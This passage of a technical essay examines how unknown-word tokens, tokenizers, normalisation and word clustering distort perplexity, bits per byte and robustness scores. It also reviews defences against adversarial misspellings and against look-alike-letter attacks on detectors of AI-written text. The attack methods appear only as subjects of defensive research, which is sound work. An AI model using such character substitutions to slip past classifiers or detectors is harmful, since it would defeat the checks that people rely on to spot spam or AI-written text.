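| Model | Numerals | Numerals, adjusted | All tokens | All tokens, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.04 | 58,443.72 | 4.28 | 8.91 |
| Separate lists | 11.78 | 495.95 | 4.19 | 6.05 |
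| Digit by digit | 263.22 | 263.22 | 4.79 | 5.88 |

On numerals, the digit-by-digit model's perplexity is more than twenty times the ordinary model's before the adjustment, but far lower after it. The ranking on all tokens also reverses, even though numerals are only 4.3% of the text. Before the adjustment, the ordinary model scores 4.28 and the digit-by-digit model 4.79. Afterwards, they score 8.91 and 5.88. Choosing between them by unadjusted overall perplexity would therefore favor the ordinary model, which cannot write most of the numbers.

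The figure of 58,443.72 is probably too high. The ordinary model and the one with separate lists have the same vocabulary and the same unknown symbols, so the correction should multiply their perplexities by the same factor. In the published results, it multiplies perplexity on numerals by about 4,900 for the ordinary model and by about 42 for the other. On all tokens, the logarithm of the factor is almost exactly twice as large for the ordinary model, as it would be if someone had applied the correction twice. With the smaller factor, the ordinary model would have a perplexity of about 507 on numerals and 6.18 on all tokens. Both rankings would still reverse, but by a much smaller margin. On a second dataset, of scientific papers, the same change would give the two models almost equal perplexities on all tokens, at about 53.7 each.

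Spithourakis and Riedel also ran a test that does not involve UNK. They had each model rank a fixed set of candidate numerals and measured how far the top choice was from the true value. On the clinical records, the median error was 22.4% for the ordinary model and 17.9% for the digit-by-digit model, which agrees with the adjusted ranking. The model with separate lists had a median error of 25.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary model's. If separate lists really lowered perplexity on numerals a hundredfold, we would expect at least some improvement in this test.

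### What toolkits do with unknown words

Papers report perplexity under several conventions and do not always state which one they use. The table applies four of them to the ten-token example, with each of the seven ordinary words given a probability of 0.01 under every convention.

| Treatment of the three unknown words | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Leave them out and report their number | 100 |
| Score each one as UNK | 36 |
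| Give each one 1/V, with a vocabulary of V = 10,000 | 398 |
| Divide the probability of UNK among 50,000 words | 926 |

SRILM, a long-established toolkit for n-gram models, leaves unknown words out of the perplexity calculation if the model has no unknown token. In *Perplexity in "ngram"*, a reply on the toolkit's mailing list, Stolcke (2007) explains that SRILM excludes words with zero probability and reports their number separately. A smaller vocabulary can still improve the score by removing hard words from the test, but readers can notice this from the reported count.

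Other evaluations include unknown words. Google's *Measuring Perplexity, Out-of-Vocabulary Rate, and N-gram Hit-Ratios* (2013) works through the sentence "I like bench-marking", in which the last word is outside the vocabulary. The model must predict "I", "like", UNK and an end-of-sentence marker, and all four predictions count toward the perplexity. The instructions report the rate of unknown words separately, here one in four. A reader can calculate the adjusted perplexity from both numbers and a word list, but not from the perplexity alone.

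Researchers still assign 1/V to unknown words. In *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications*, Skura (2026) trained three models that relate words to their neighbours, each on a different-sized collection of health publications. To avoid dividing by zero, Skura gave each word outside a model's vocabulary a probability of 1/V. These words made up 3.67%, 2.37% and 1.151% of the words, and the models' perplexities were 12.15, 9.95 and 16.4, respectively.

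This convention gives every unknown word a fixed probability of 1/V, so it doesn't reward a model for expecting UNK. But it penalizes unknown words least when the vocabulary is smallest. In Skura's models, an unknown word gets a probability of 1/6,032 with the smallest vocabulary and 1/76,219 with the largest. The probabilities also add up to more than 1, because those of the known words already sum to 1 before any unknown words are added. Skura also reports the affected shares, which is useful for the same reason as SRILM's count.

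An unknown token can also make the out-of-vocabulary count useless. In 2017 an SRILM user asked why English sentences had such high perplexities under a model trained on a big corpus. Three examples scored between about 4,600 and 79,000, yet SRILM reported no out-of-vocabulary words in them. Stolcke (2017), in *perplexity results*, replied that the user had switched on the unknown token, which "could mask big divergence in the vocabulary". With that setting, SRILM treats every unfamiliar word as an occurrence of a known symbol, so the count stays at zero. He suggested checking capitals and accents, and retraining without the unknown token to see how many words were missing from the vocabulary.

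In this case UNK seems to have raised the perplexity. That can happen when UNK was rare in training, because the model then gives it a very low probability. The high perplexity was visible, but UNK hid its likely cause. Whether UNK lowers or raises perplexity depends on how often it occurred in training, which the developer controls when setting the vocabulary.

### Bits per byte

Subword models have mostly eliminated UNK, but their perplexities are still hard to compare because each tokenizer splits the same text into a different number of tokens. Taylor and McCoy measured the effect on WikiText-2, a standard test text from Wikipedia. The Mixtral tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity of 4.104, better than Gemma 3 27B's 4.740. When Taylor and McCoy divided each model's total loss by Llama 3's token count instead, Mixtral's perplexity rose to 4.989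 and Gemma's to 4.899, which made Gemma's the better score.

Unfamiliar text exaggerates the difference. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) considers a tokenizer applied to a script absent from its training data. The tokenizer breaks the text into small pieces, down to single bytes, and the extra tokens lower the average loss per token even though the model has learned nothing about the language. Suppose a model's total loss on a twelve-byte word is 24 bits, where the loss for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits. If the tokenizer splits the word into three tokens, the average is 8 bits and the perplexity is 256. If it splits the word into twelve, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, so the less familiar string gets the better score, as it does with UNK.

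Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss by a number that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer. For a text of N tokens and B bytes,

bits per byte = −(1/B) · Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) = (N/B) · log₂(perplexity)

The twelve-byte word scores 2 bits per byte however the tokenizer splits it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare models with different tokenizations on 18,523 documents from the validation set of OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. The usual calculation counts only the tokenizer's own segmentation of the text, although other token sequences can spell the same string.

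The bits-per-byte formula makes sense only when the mapping from text to tokens is lossless. Suppose UNK replaces "Zorvaquil" and the model gives UNK a probability of 0.3. The loss is 1.7 bits, and dividing it by the nine bytes of the name gives 0.19 bits per byte. This is an excellent score, even though the model cannot write the name. At the same probability, a longer name would score even better because the same loss would be divided by more bytes.

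Bits per byte is not quite neutral between tokenizers, even lossless ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed this with their untrained models, in which every token is equally likely. With a larger vocabulary, it takes more bits to encode each token but fewer tokens to encode the text, and the two effects don't cancel. The vocabulary size that gave the best score was about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. Part of any difference in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers may therefore come from the tokenizers rather than from what the models learned.

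The way text is stored also distorts comparisons across languages. UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a letter of the Hindi script. The first of those three bytes is always the same, and the second has only two possible values. A model that has learned only this about Hindi already predicts two out of three bytes with very little loss.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also asked whether fewer bits per byte means a more capable model. They used 85 versions of one network, which other researchers had trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Fewer bits per byte were at most weakly associated with better test scores, with correlations of −0.30 for school mathematics, −0.28 and −0.22 for two programming tests, and 0.02 for a grammar test. The test scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Because the versions differed mainly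 in their tokenizers, the result is also little evidence of how well bits per byte tracks a single model's progress during training.

In a multiple-choice test, a model's loss on the correct answer includes one term for giving any of the listed options and another for choosing the right one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second term. In 49 released models, most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the first. A model can therefore reduce its loss by many bits by predicting the expected form of an answer, while choosing no better than before.

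The saving can also hide a bad choice, because bits per byte doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a byte-level model is given "Zorvaqui" and assigns "l" and "n" a probability of 0.5 each. It can't predict which of the two medicines comes next, and its loss on that byte is one bit. An even split between "grey" and "gray" adds the same loss, though either spelling would be harmless. Over the 17 bytes of "Zorvaquil 37.5 mg", one bit comes to 0.06 bits per byte, and over a whole test set it barely changes the average.

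## Coarsening used as a defence against misspellings

Discarding part of a string can help when that part is a mistake. Spammers deliberately misspell words so that filters miss them but readers still understand them. If a front end maps "beautiful" and its misspellings to the same code, the misspellings no longer help the spammer, because the classifier receives the same input for all of them.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested such a front end, mainly on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The simulated attacker could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside a word, but could not change the first or last letter or edit very short or very common words. It tried every permitted edit until one changed the classifier's answer. In a check of 50 successfully attacked reviews, human readers still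 found the original sentiment in 48.

### Three choices for an unrecognised word

The defence is a word recogniser, a second neural network that tries to correct misspellings before the text reaches the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. It uses this representation and the surrounding words to pick one of 10,000 words or output UNK.

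Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways to handle an UNK. The recogniser can pass through the original string. It can substitute a neutral word such as "a", which is about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. Or it can fall back on a larger recogniser, trained on more reviews, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

The neutral word is the coarsest choice. It merges all unrecognised words, as UNK does, but doesn't mark where they were.

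### Sensitivity

An attacker who can produce many different inputs to the classifier has a better chance of finding one that it gets wrong. Pruthi and colleagues therefore measure a recogniser's sensitivity, which is the share of distinct codes that a set of altered versions of one sentence produces. For n altered versions s₁, …, sₙ of a sentence s,

sensitivity = average over s of [ number of distinct codes among V(W(s₁)), …, V(W(sₙ)) ] / n

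Here W is the recogniser, and V converts its output into the codes that the classifier reads. In the made-up example below, the recogniser corrects two of five misspellings of "beautiful" and outputs UNK for the rest. The classifier reads word pieces, so each spelling has its own code.

| Misspelling | Recogniser's output | Pass through | Neutral word | Larger recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beuatiful | beautiful | beautiful | beautiful | beautiful |
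| beutiful | beautiful | beautiful | beautiful | beautiful |
| beatiful | UNK | beatiful | a | beautiful |
| beaytiful | UNK | beaytiful | a | bountiful |
| beautxiful | UNK | beautxiful | a | dutiful |
| Sensitivity | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The larger recogniser gets three words right, one more than the neutral-word method, but it also gives the attacker more inputs to try. If the classifier took whole words as input and had none of the three misspellings in its vocabulary, they would all become UNK, and passing them through would also give a sensitivity of 0.4.

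Low sensitivity is easy to achieve on its own. A front end that turned every sentence into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity, 1/n, but the classifier behind it would be useless.

### Results with BERT

The most accurate classifier in the study was BERT, a 2018 language model that reads word pieces. Newer models have overtaken it, so these figures are useful for comparing the defences but not for judging current accuracy. All are percentages, measured against an attacker who could use any of the four kinds of edit.

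| Defence | Word error | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Pass through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Larger recogniser | 6.9 | 14.7 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

A single well-chosen edit lowers BERT's accuracy below 50%. Backing off to a neutral word restores the most accuracy, despite producing the most word errors. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the neutral backoff's low sensitivity. Its lead over the larger recogniser is only two percentage points with one edit and half a point with two, so the BERT results alone are weak evidence for this explanation.

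The results for a classifier that reads whole words are better evidence. After one edit, its accuracy was 63.2% with pass-through and 59.6% with the larger recogniser. The larger recogniser again made fewer word errors, but this time it had the higher sensitivity (13.1% against 11.3%). Without any defence, one edit lowered this classifier's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%, a drop less than half the size of BERT's. Most misspellings became UNK, which left the attacker few distinct inputs.

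Adding misspelled reviews to BERT's training data did little to protect it against misspellings. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, its accuracy after one edit was 41.0% when the added reviews had random edits and 47.0% when they had edits that had fooled the classifier.

### The cost to correctly spelled names

Sentiment rarely depends on the name of an actor or a film, but names matter more in paraphrase detection, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 pairs of unattacked sentences, replacing unrecognised words with a neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%, or ten more wrong answers. Pruthi and colleagues found that the recogniser had rewritten some correctly spelled names. Passing unrecognised words through unchanged did not lower accuracy on the same pairs.

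| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| Pass through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral word | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Two edits lower the score by only 1.5 points with the neutral word, compared with 7.5 for pass-through. Most of this difference comes from the neutral word's lower starting score, so judging the defences by their drop under attack overstates its advantage. After two edits it is ahead by one point (two pairs out of 200), and it is behind in the other two columns.

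Pruthi and colleagues also criticise the evaluation of this type of recogniser that Sakaguchi and colleagues published in 2017, because it attacked and scored only words in the training vocabulary. Under that rule, a recogniser could learn a handful of words, ignore all others and still score 100%, just as a language model with only UNK in its vocabulary gets a perfect perplexity. The word error rates that Pruthi and colleagues reported in 2019 include unseen words, which made up 5.25% of the test text.

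### Robust encodings

A word recogniser can still turn different misspellings of one word into different words. In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues replaced the recogniser with a fixed table that clusters similarly spelled words. All the words in a cluster get the same code, as do most of their misspellings. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of "bird" and "brid", which the classifier can no longer tell apart.

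The table starts from 100,000 common words. An unlisted string that is one edit away from a listed word gets that word's code. If several listed words are one edit away, it gets the code of the most frequent one. Any other string gets a catch-all code, so "Zorvaquil" and "Zorvaquin" would still be indistinguishable.

Jones and colleagues describe two competing aims, stability and fidelity. Stability is high when few misspellings of a word change its code, and fidelity is high when the codes still distinguish the words that a classifier needs to distinguish. Their example uses "at", "aunt", "abet", "abrupt" and "about". The string "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", so if those two words have different codes, an attacker can change the code of at least one of them. Putting all five words in one cluster prevents this, but then the classifier can't tell "at" from "about".

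A compromise gives "at" and "aunt" the same code and "about" a different one. Only "abet" is then still exposed to typos, because it shares the misspelling "aet" with "at" and "abot" with "about". "Abet" is rare, so this matters little on average.

To find such compromises automatically, let ρ(w) be the frequency of word w and let B(w) be the set of codes that w and its misspellings can receive. Then

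stability = − Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

fidelity = − Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

The vector v(w) has a 1 in the position of w and 0 everywhere else, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the cluster of w. The algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and merges clusters as long as this improves γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability. When γ is 0, the objective is stability alone, and any two words that share a misspelling go in one cluster, along with all words linked to them through other words. The main experiments used a γ of 0.3.

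For two single words with frequencies a and b, the fidelity formula gives a loss of 2ab/(a + b) when they merge. For example, the misspelling "prednisolne" is one edit away from the names of two steroids, prednisone and prednisolone. Suppose prednisone occurs three times per million words and prednisolone once, and neither shares a misspelling with any other word. Merging them leaves prednisolone with one possible code instead of two, which raises stability by 1 per million. Fidelity falls by 2 · 3 · 1/4, or 1.5 per million. With γ = 0.3, the net change is 0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 1.5 = 0.25, so the algorithm merges them. At this γ, it merges every isolated pair of this kind, because the loss of fidelity is never more than twice the frequency of the rarer word.

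The code for a cluster is its most frequent word, so the classifier would receive "prednisone" in both cases. The formula has no term for how much the difference matters. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that how much it matters depends on the task. In their example, a program that separates odd numbers from even ones can treat 2 and 6 alike, but one that computes remainders after division by 3 cannot.

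Jones and colleagues tested the method on six language tasks against an attacker who could make one edit inside every word. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under this rule. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a system answers correctly for every permitted variant. They could compute it exactly for systems using their clusters because the variants of a sentence usually share a few codes, and in 46% of the test examples they all have the same one. For the other systems, they could only search for a variant that caused an error, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy.

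| System | No attack | Search for harmful edits | Every permitted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
| BERT with word recogniser and neutral word | 78.2 | 35.3 | – |
| BERT with clusters, γ = 0 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with clusters, γ = 0.3 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The clusters protect BERT far better than the recogniser does, but they lower its accuracy on ordinary text by about ten points. The loss varies by task. With γ = 0.3, it is 3.9 points on the paraphrase task from the 2019 study and 15.5 points on the largest entailment test. On a smaller entailment test, robust accuracy is 49.8%, no better than chance.

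### Tests in which the correct answer changes

The robust accuracies above come from edits that are not supposed to change the correct answer. A system gains on such a test by ignoring differences and is penalised only indirectly for ignoring too many. In a test of 100 sentence pairs, for example, ten might differ only in the name of a medicine and so differ in meaning. If a classifier that receives the names answers all 100 correctly, but an attacker can flip 30 of those answers, including three of the ten, its robust accuracy is 70%.

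The neutral word makes the two sentences in each of the ten pairs identical, so the classifier labels them as paraphrases and gets all ten wrong. If the attacker can now flip only ten of the other 90 answers, robust accuracy rises to 80%, even though the system can no longer distinguish between the medicines. The ten wrong answers are also perfectly stable, because no misspelling of the names changes them.

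A test that exposes the loss has to change the correct answer. The tester takes a pair of sentences that both mention Zorvaquil and replaces one mention with Zorvaquin, a different name that is correctly spelled. The answer should change from "same" to "different", but a system that has discarded the names will repeat its first answer. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018), a study of programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another, calls this tendency "insensitivity". It recommends measuring accuracy separately on the examples whose correct label changed. Otherwise, failures on a few name changes would barely affect the average.

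*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines the same kind of failure for neural networks in general, as two inputs that have different correct answers but the same internal representation. Finding such a pair in a neural network requires a search, whereas anyone who knows the mapping used by a lossy front end can write one down.

The best measurements of how much a robustness score can hide come from images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images if no pixel changed by more than a fixed amount. They then made changes within that limit that turned one digit into another for human viewers. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images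 altered by an automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand, the latter being close to chance. The more robust classifiers they tested disagreed with people more often.

They also prove that no simple rule about the size of a change can avoid the problem in general. A distance measure that always put inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different answers would already solve the classification task. Counting edited letters has this weakness too, since "trial" and "trail" are a single swap apart. Jones and colleagues built a second set of clusters against an attacker who may shuffle all the interior letters of a word, so "trial" and "trail" necessarily get the same code. Average accuracy was 81.4% with and without the attack, which is perfect robustness by the usual measure, but that measure doesn't show which words the system has merged.

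### Normalisation and repair in recent systems

Several studies from 2026 apply coarsening to single characters to protect detectors of AI-written text. A common attack on these detectors replaces Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а". Standard compatibility normalisation does not merge Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), the attack succeeded 41% of the time with or without this normalisation, and 2% of the time after a table mapped the look-alikes to Latin letters.

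A larger replacement table can damage more ordinary text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared 47 hand-picked replacements with the Unicode Consortium's full list of look-alikes, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters. The full list removed 98.0% of the attacker's substitutions, and the short one removed 61.8%. But the full list also altered 15% of the unattacked documents, against 3% for the short one, and caused four of nine detectors to flag more human writing as AI-generated. The short list did not cause this in any detector, and detection recovered about as well with it. Shill and Nandi found the damage only because they also ran the cleaning step on ordinary human text.

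The timing of normalisation matters as well. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained and tested a detector with every combination of raw and normalised text. These are the shares of AI-written texts it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones:

| Training text | Test text | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalised | 96.57% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52% |
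| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48% |

Normalising the training text turned 35.4% of the examples from one large collection into copies of others. This removed the attacked versions that the detector could have learned from. Normalising the test text helped against only two of the twelve kinds of attack, look-alike letters and invisible characters.

Word-level coarsening has a poor record with newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a repair step before four language models that lose accuracy when letters in their questions are swapped. The step detected damaged words fairly well (F-score 0.77–0.81) and replaced each word it flagged with a common word of similar spelling. This restored the original word in 67–70% of cases, but it did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the eight combinations of model and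 task, and it significantly lowered accuracy for one. With only 100 questions per combination, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The result does not contradict the gains of 2019, because the tasks differ. A film review usually has several words that point to its sentiment, but a mathematics question may state a number only once. If a typing error turns 37.5 into 35.7, a spelling corrector has no basis for changing it, because 35.7 is also a valid number. When Zhu and colleagues supplied the original words, accuracy recovered completely.

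Zhu and colleagues argue that a wrong repair can do more harm than the misspelling. A fluent wrong word changes the meaning and removes the odd string of fragments that could have signalled a problem. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), on security weaknesses in systems built around language models, recommends checking the original text alongside the normalised version and logging every character that normalisation removed or replaced. For word clusters, such a log would record that the front end had changed "prednisolone" in a prescription to "prednisone".

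## Subwords and bytes: mappings without an unknown flag

Most language models now use subword tokenizers. These can encode an unfamiliar word without discarding it or guessing at a correction, but they don't flag it as new.

### Byte-pair encoding on four words

To build a vocabulary, byte-pair encoding first splits each word into characters and adds an end-of-word symbol. It then counts the pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and repeats the process. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015; conference version 2016) illustrate this in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider".

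If each word occurs once, five pairs tie at two occurrences: l o, o w, w e, e r and r ·. The published example starts with r ·.

| Merge | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|
| r and · become r· | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| l and o become lo | lo w · / lo w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| lo and w become low | low · / low e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| e and r· become er· | low · / low e s t · / n e w er· / w i d er· |

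The four merged symbols bring the vocabulary from the original 11 entries to 15. Real tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges.

To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lower", which is not one of the four words, starts as l o w e r · and ends as low er·, two familiar pieces that spell the word exactly.

### WordPiece, Unigram and byte fallback

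*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises how two other common algorithms, WordPiece and Unigram, differ. WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges symbols, but it favours merges that make the training text more probable, rather than simply the most frequent pair. To encode a word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats this on what is left. Unigram instead starts with a very large vocabulary and cuts it down to the subset that makes the training text most probable. It can also pick among a word's possible segmentations at random during training, so that the model sees more than one.

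A tokenizer can handle characters missing from its vocabulary with byte fallback, which adds 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. Suppose the vocabulary lacks "µ", the sign for "micro". In the dose "37.5 µg", the tokenizer replaces the sign with the tokens for bytes 194 and 181, which the decoder can turn back into "µ". Without the fallback, "µ" would become an unknown token.

The fallback works only if the list of bytes is complete. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found that the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, lacks byte 241. The tokenizer inserts an end-of-document marker wherever this byte occurs. Unicode has so far assigned no characters that use this byte, so ordinary text won't trigger the fault, but corrupted or malicious input could.

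### An unknown count of zero

A lossless mapping meets the condition in Gastaldi and colleagues' theorem and keeps Zorvaquil and Zorvaquin distinct, so a tester can measure whether the model treats them differently. But the operator loses a warning available with a whole-word vocabulary, where the share of UNKs roughly measures how much of a text is unfamiliar. With complete byte coverage, that share is always zero, even for random letters.

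Sennrich and colleagues' results show that having zero unknown tokens means little. In a German news text, 1,079 words had not occurred in the training data, even though the word list had 1.75 million entries. Byte-pair encoding reduced the number of unknown tokens to zero with a vocabulary of 63,000. On a later news text, Sennrich and colleagues compared the words in each system's translation with those in a human translation, and calculated separate F-scores for words that were absent from the training data.

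| System | German, all words | German, unseen words | Russian, all words | Russian, unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words with UNK | 56.7 | 0.0 | 54.2 | 0.0 |
| Whole words with a back-off dictionary | 58.1 | 36.8 | 54.8 | 6.6 |
| Subwords | 58.5 | 33.6 | 55.8 | 18.3 |

Subwords clearly improve on UNK, but scores on unseen words remain far below scores on all words. In German, subwords do slightly worse on unseen words than the dictionary system, which copies any word it can't find. Copying works well there because many of the unseen words are names. Almost none of this shows in the overall scores, since unseen words make up only 2.6% of the German test and 1.5% of the Russian one.

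The errors also become harder to spot. For "asinine situation", the dictionary system left "asinine" in English, which stands out in a German sentence. One subword system wrote "Asinin-Situation", which looks like a German compound but isn't the right word (the human translator wrote "dumme Situation").

### Where text still gets lost

Many tokenizers that developers describe as lossless preserve only what remains after normalisation. Kudo and Richardson's *SentencePiece* (2018), which describes a widely used tokenizer library, states the guarantee as

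decode(encode(normalise(text))) = normalise(text)

*Morpheus* (2026) encoded and decoded 5,000 lines of Turkish text and compared each result with the original. Byte-level byte-pair encoding restored every line. The ordinary byte-pair and Unigram tokenizers each restored 98.7%, leaving about 65 lines changed. These failures came from normalisation and the handling of spaces, not from splitting words into subwords. A test on isolated lower-case words did not reveal the problem, because both tokenizers restored every word.

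Skipping normalisation also has a drawback. *TokSuite* (2025) notes that the vocabulary can then contain two tokens for "é" that look identical but consist of different bytes, and the model has to learn that they mean the same thing.

Lost spaces are particularly harmful in computer code. Suppose a Python program has the line "if dose > 40:", followed by an indented "warn()" and then "stop()". The program stops only doses above 40 if "stop()" is also indented, and every dose if it isn't. A tokenizer that removes indentation encodes both versions identically. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compared four tokenizers for Turkish models on 540 files in 18 programming languages. The round-trip rates were 0%, 49% and 96% for three of them, and 100% for the paper's own, which keeps indentation.

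Other developers have had the same problem. *ERNIE-Code* (2022) had to add tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks to the tokenizer of mT5, a multilingual text model. The tokenizer of the related T5 model drops line breaks by default and, as *GIRT-Model* (2024) reports, also produces an unknown token for an HTML comment marker.

A tokenizer's vocabulary can also lack a whole script. *UNKs Everywhere* (2020) tested multilingual BERT as a parser on languages absent from its training data. The model linked 24.4% of words correctly on average in three languages whose scripts its vocabulary covered, but only 7.3% in Amharic, whose script was new to it. Amharic may simply be harder to parse, so comparing tokenizers within Amharic is more informative. Adapting the model to Amharic with its original tokenizer raised the score to 19.4%, and one version with a new tokenizer reached 34.0%. That version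 had no advantage in the other three languages (29.8% against 29.9%), so the original tokenizer was probably a large part of the problem in Amharic.

Counting unknown tokens can expose such a gap in coverage, but some tokenizers delete text without producing an unknown token. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) found two such tokenizers, both with an unknown rate of exactly zero. One removed every occurrence of a letter found in common Sindhi function words and, in the worst case, reduced a sentence to seven isolated characters. The other dropped individual Latin letters from text that mixed languages. The loss was visible only after decoding the tokens and comparing the result with the original.

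Unlike an UNK, a deletion leaves no mark in the text. If a tokenizer deleted "µ" from "37.5 µg", the model would receive "37.5 g", a valid quantity that is a million times too large.

### Familiar pieces with the wrong meaning

Even if every letter of a new word reaches the model, the model applies to the word's pieces what it learned about them in other words. Sennrich and colleagues traced one such error. When their system had to write "rakfisk", a Norwegian fish dish, in Russian letters, it produced the equivalent of "prafisk". The training data contained a name that the tokenizer had split as p, rak, ri, ti in Latin letters and as pra, krit, i in Russian ones. The system had learned from this that "rak" corresponds to "pra".

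*Evaluating Subword Tokenization* (Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) calls a segmentation "alien" if at least two of its pieces are unrelated to the word's meaning. The GPT-3 tokenizer splits "jogging" into "j" and "ogging", neither of which has anything to do with running. "Ogging" also occurs in "flogging". GPT-4's tokenizer splits "hiked" into "h" and "iked", which also occurs in "liked". By contrast, splitting "neutralised" into "neutral" and "ised" is morphological, because the division follows the meaningful parts of the word.

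Batsuren and colleagues trained four models to judge whether a definition fits a word, and tested them on words that had not appeared in this training. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Word has its own token | Morphological pieces | Alien pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 93.3 | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| BERT | 95.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 95.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 |

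Accuracy is 4 to 7 points lower for words split into alien pieces than for words split into morphological ones, which in turn score 18 to 23 points lower than words with their own token. Segmentation may not cause either difference, because each column contains different words, and words with their own token are usually more common.

Other evidence is mixed. At judging whether two words are related, three of the four models did better on pairs split into alien pieces than on pairs in which both words had their own token. Sennrich and colleagues found that a system could produce *Forschung*, the German for "research", from two-letter fragments. Meaningless pieces make a word harder to learn, but a model can still learn it if it has seen the combination often enough.

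The risk is greater when a new word shares a piece with a familiar one. Batsuren and colleagues gave a RoBERTa model the sentences "A woman in orange sunglasses jogs" and "A person is jogging", and it gave a probability of 0.988 that the first implies the second. When they replaced the verbs with the obscure words "embogs" and "shogging", the probability was still 0.836. In this hand-picked example, the model made a confident mistake without any unknown token in its input. Its confidence could drop only because the lossless mapping gave the two pairs of verbs different codes.

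### One string, many segmentations

A subword vocabulary can usually spell the same string in several ways. With the 15 entries from the four-word example, "low" can be l o w, lo w or low, and the ending can be e r ·, e r· or er·. "Lower" therefore has nine segmentations. The tokenizer always produces the canonical segmentation, low er·, but the model also assigns some probability to the other eight. The full probability of the string is the sum

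P(string) = Σ P(t), over all token sequences t that spell the string

Cao and Rimell argue for evaluating models on this sum in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021), because the result then depends less on the tokenizer's choice. The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so adding them all up is impractical. Cao and Rimell estimate the sum by drawing K segmentations at random from a simpler distribution Q:

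P(string) ≈ (1/K) · Σ P(tₖ) / Q(tₖ)

Dividing by Q corrects for the fact that some segmentations are more likely to turn up in the sample than others.

Suppose a model gives the canonical segmentation of "lower" a probability of 0.0095 and the other eight segmentations a total of 0.0005. The loss is 4.66 if we count only the canonical segmentation and 4.61 if we count all nine, a difference of about 1%. In real models the gap is usually smaller. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found a gap of at most 0.5% of the log-likelihood in most cases, though it was larger for text with long, complex words.

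Unfamiliar medicine names probably have some of the larger gaps. But leaving out the other segmentations can only underestimate the probability the model assigns to a string, so it is unlikely to hide unfamiliar text from a monitor that looks for high losses. Whether the model gives the same answers when it receives one of the other segmentations is a separate question.

### The probability of a single word

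A different error makes words look too probable. Pimentel and Meister (2024) point out in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* that many tokenizers, including those of the GPT models, mark where a word begins but not where it ends. After "She saw the", the token "_mark" could be the whole word "mark" or the start of "marker" or "marked". The token's probability includes all of these cases, so it is too high for "mark" alone.

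Let N(x) be the probability that the next token after the text x begins a new word or ends the text. Pimentel and Meister's correction is then

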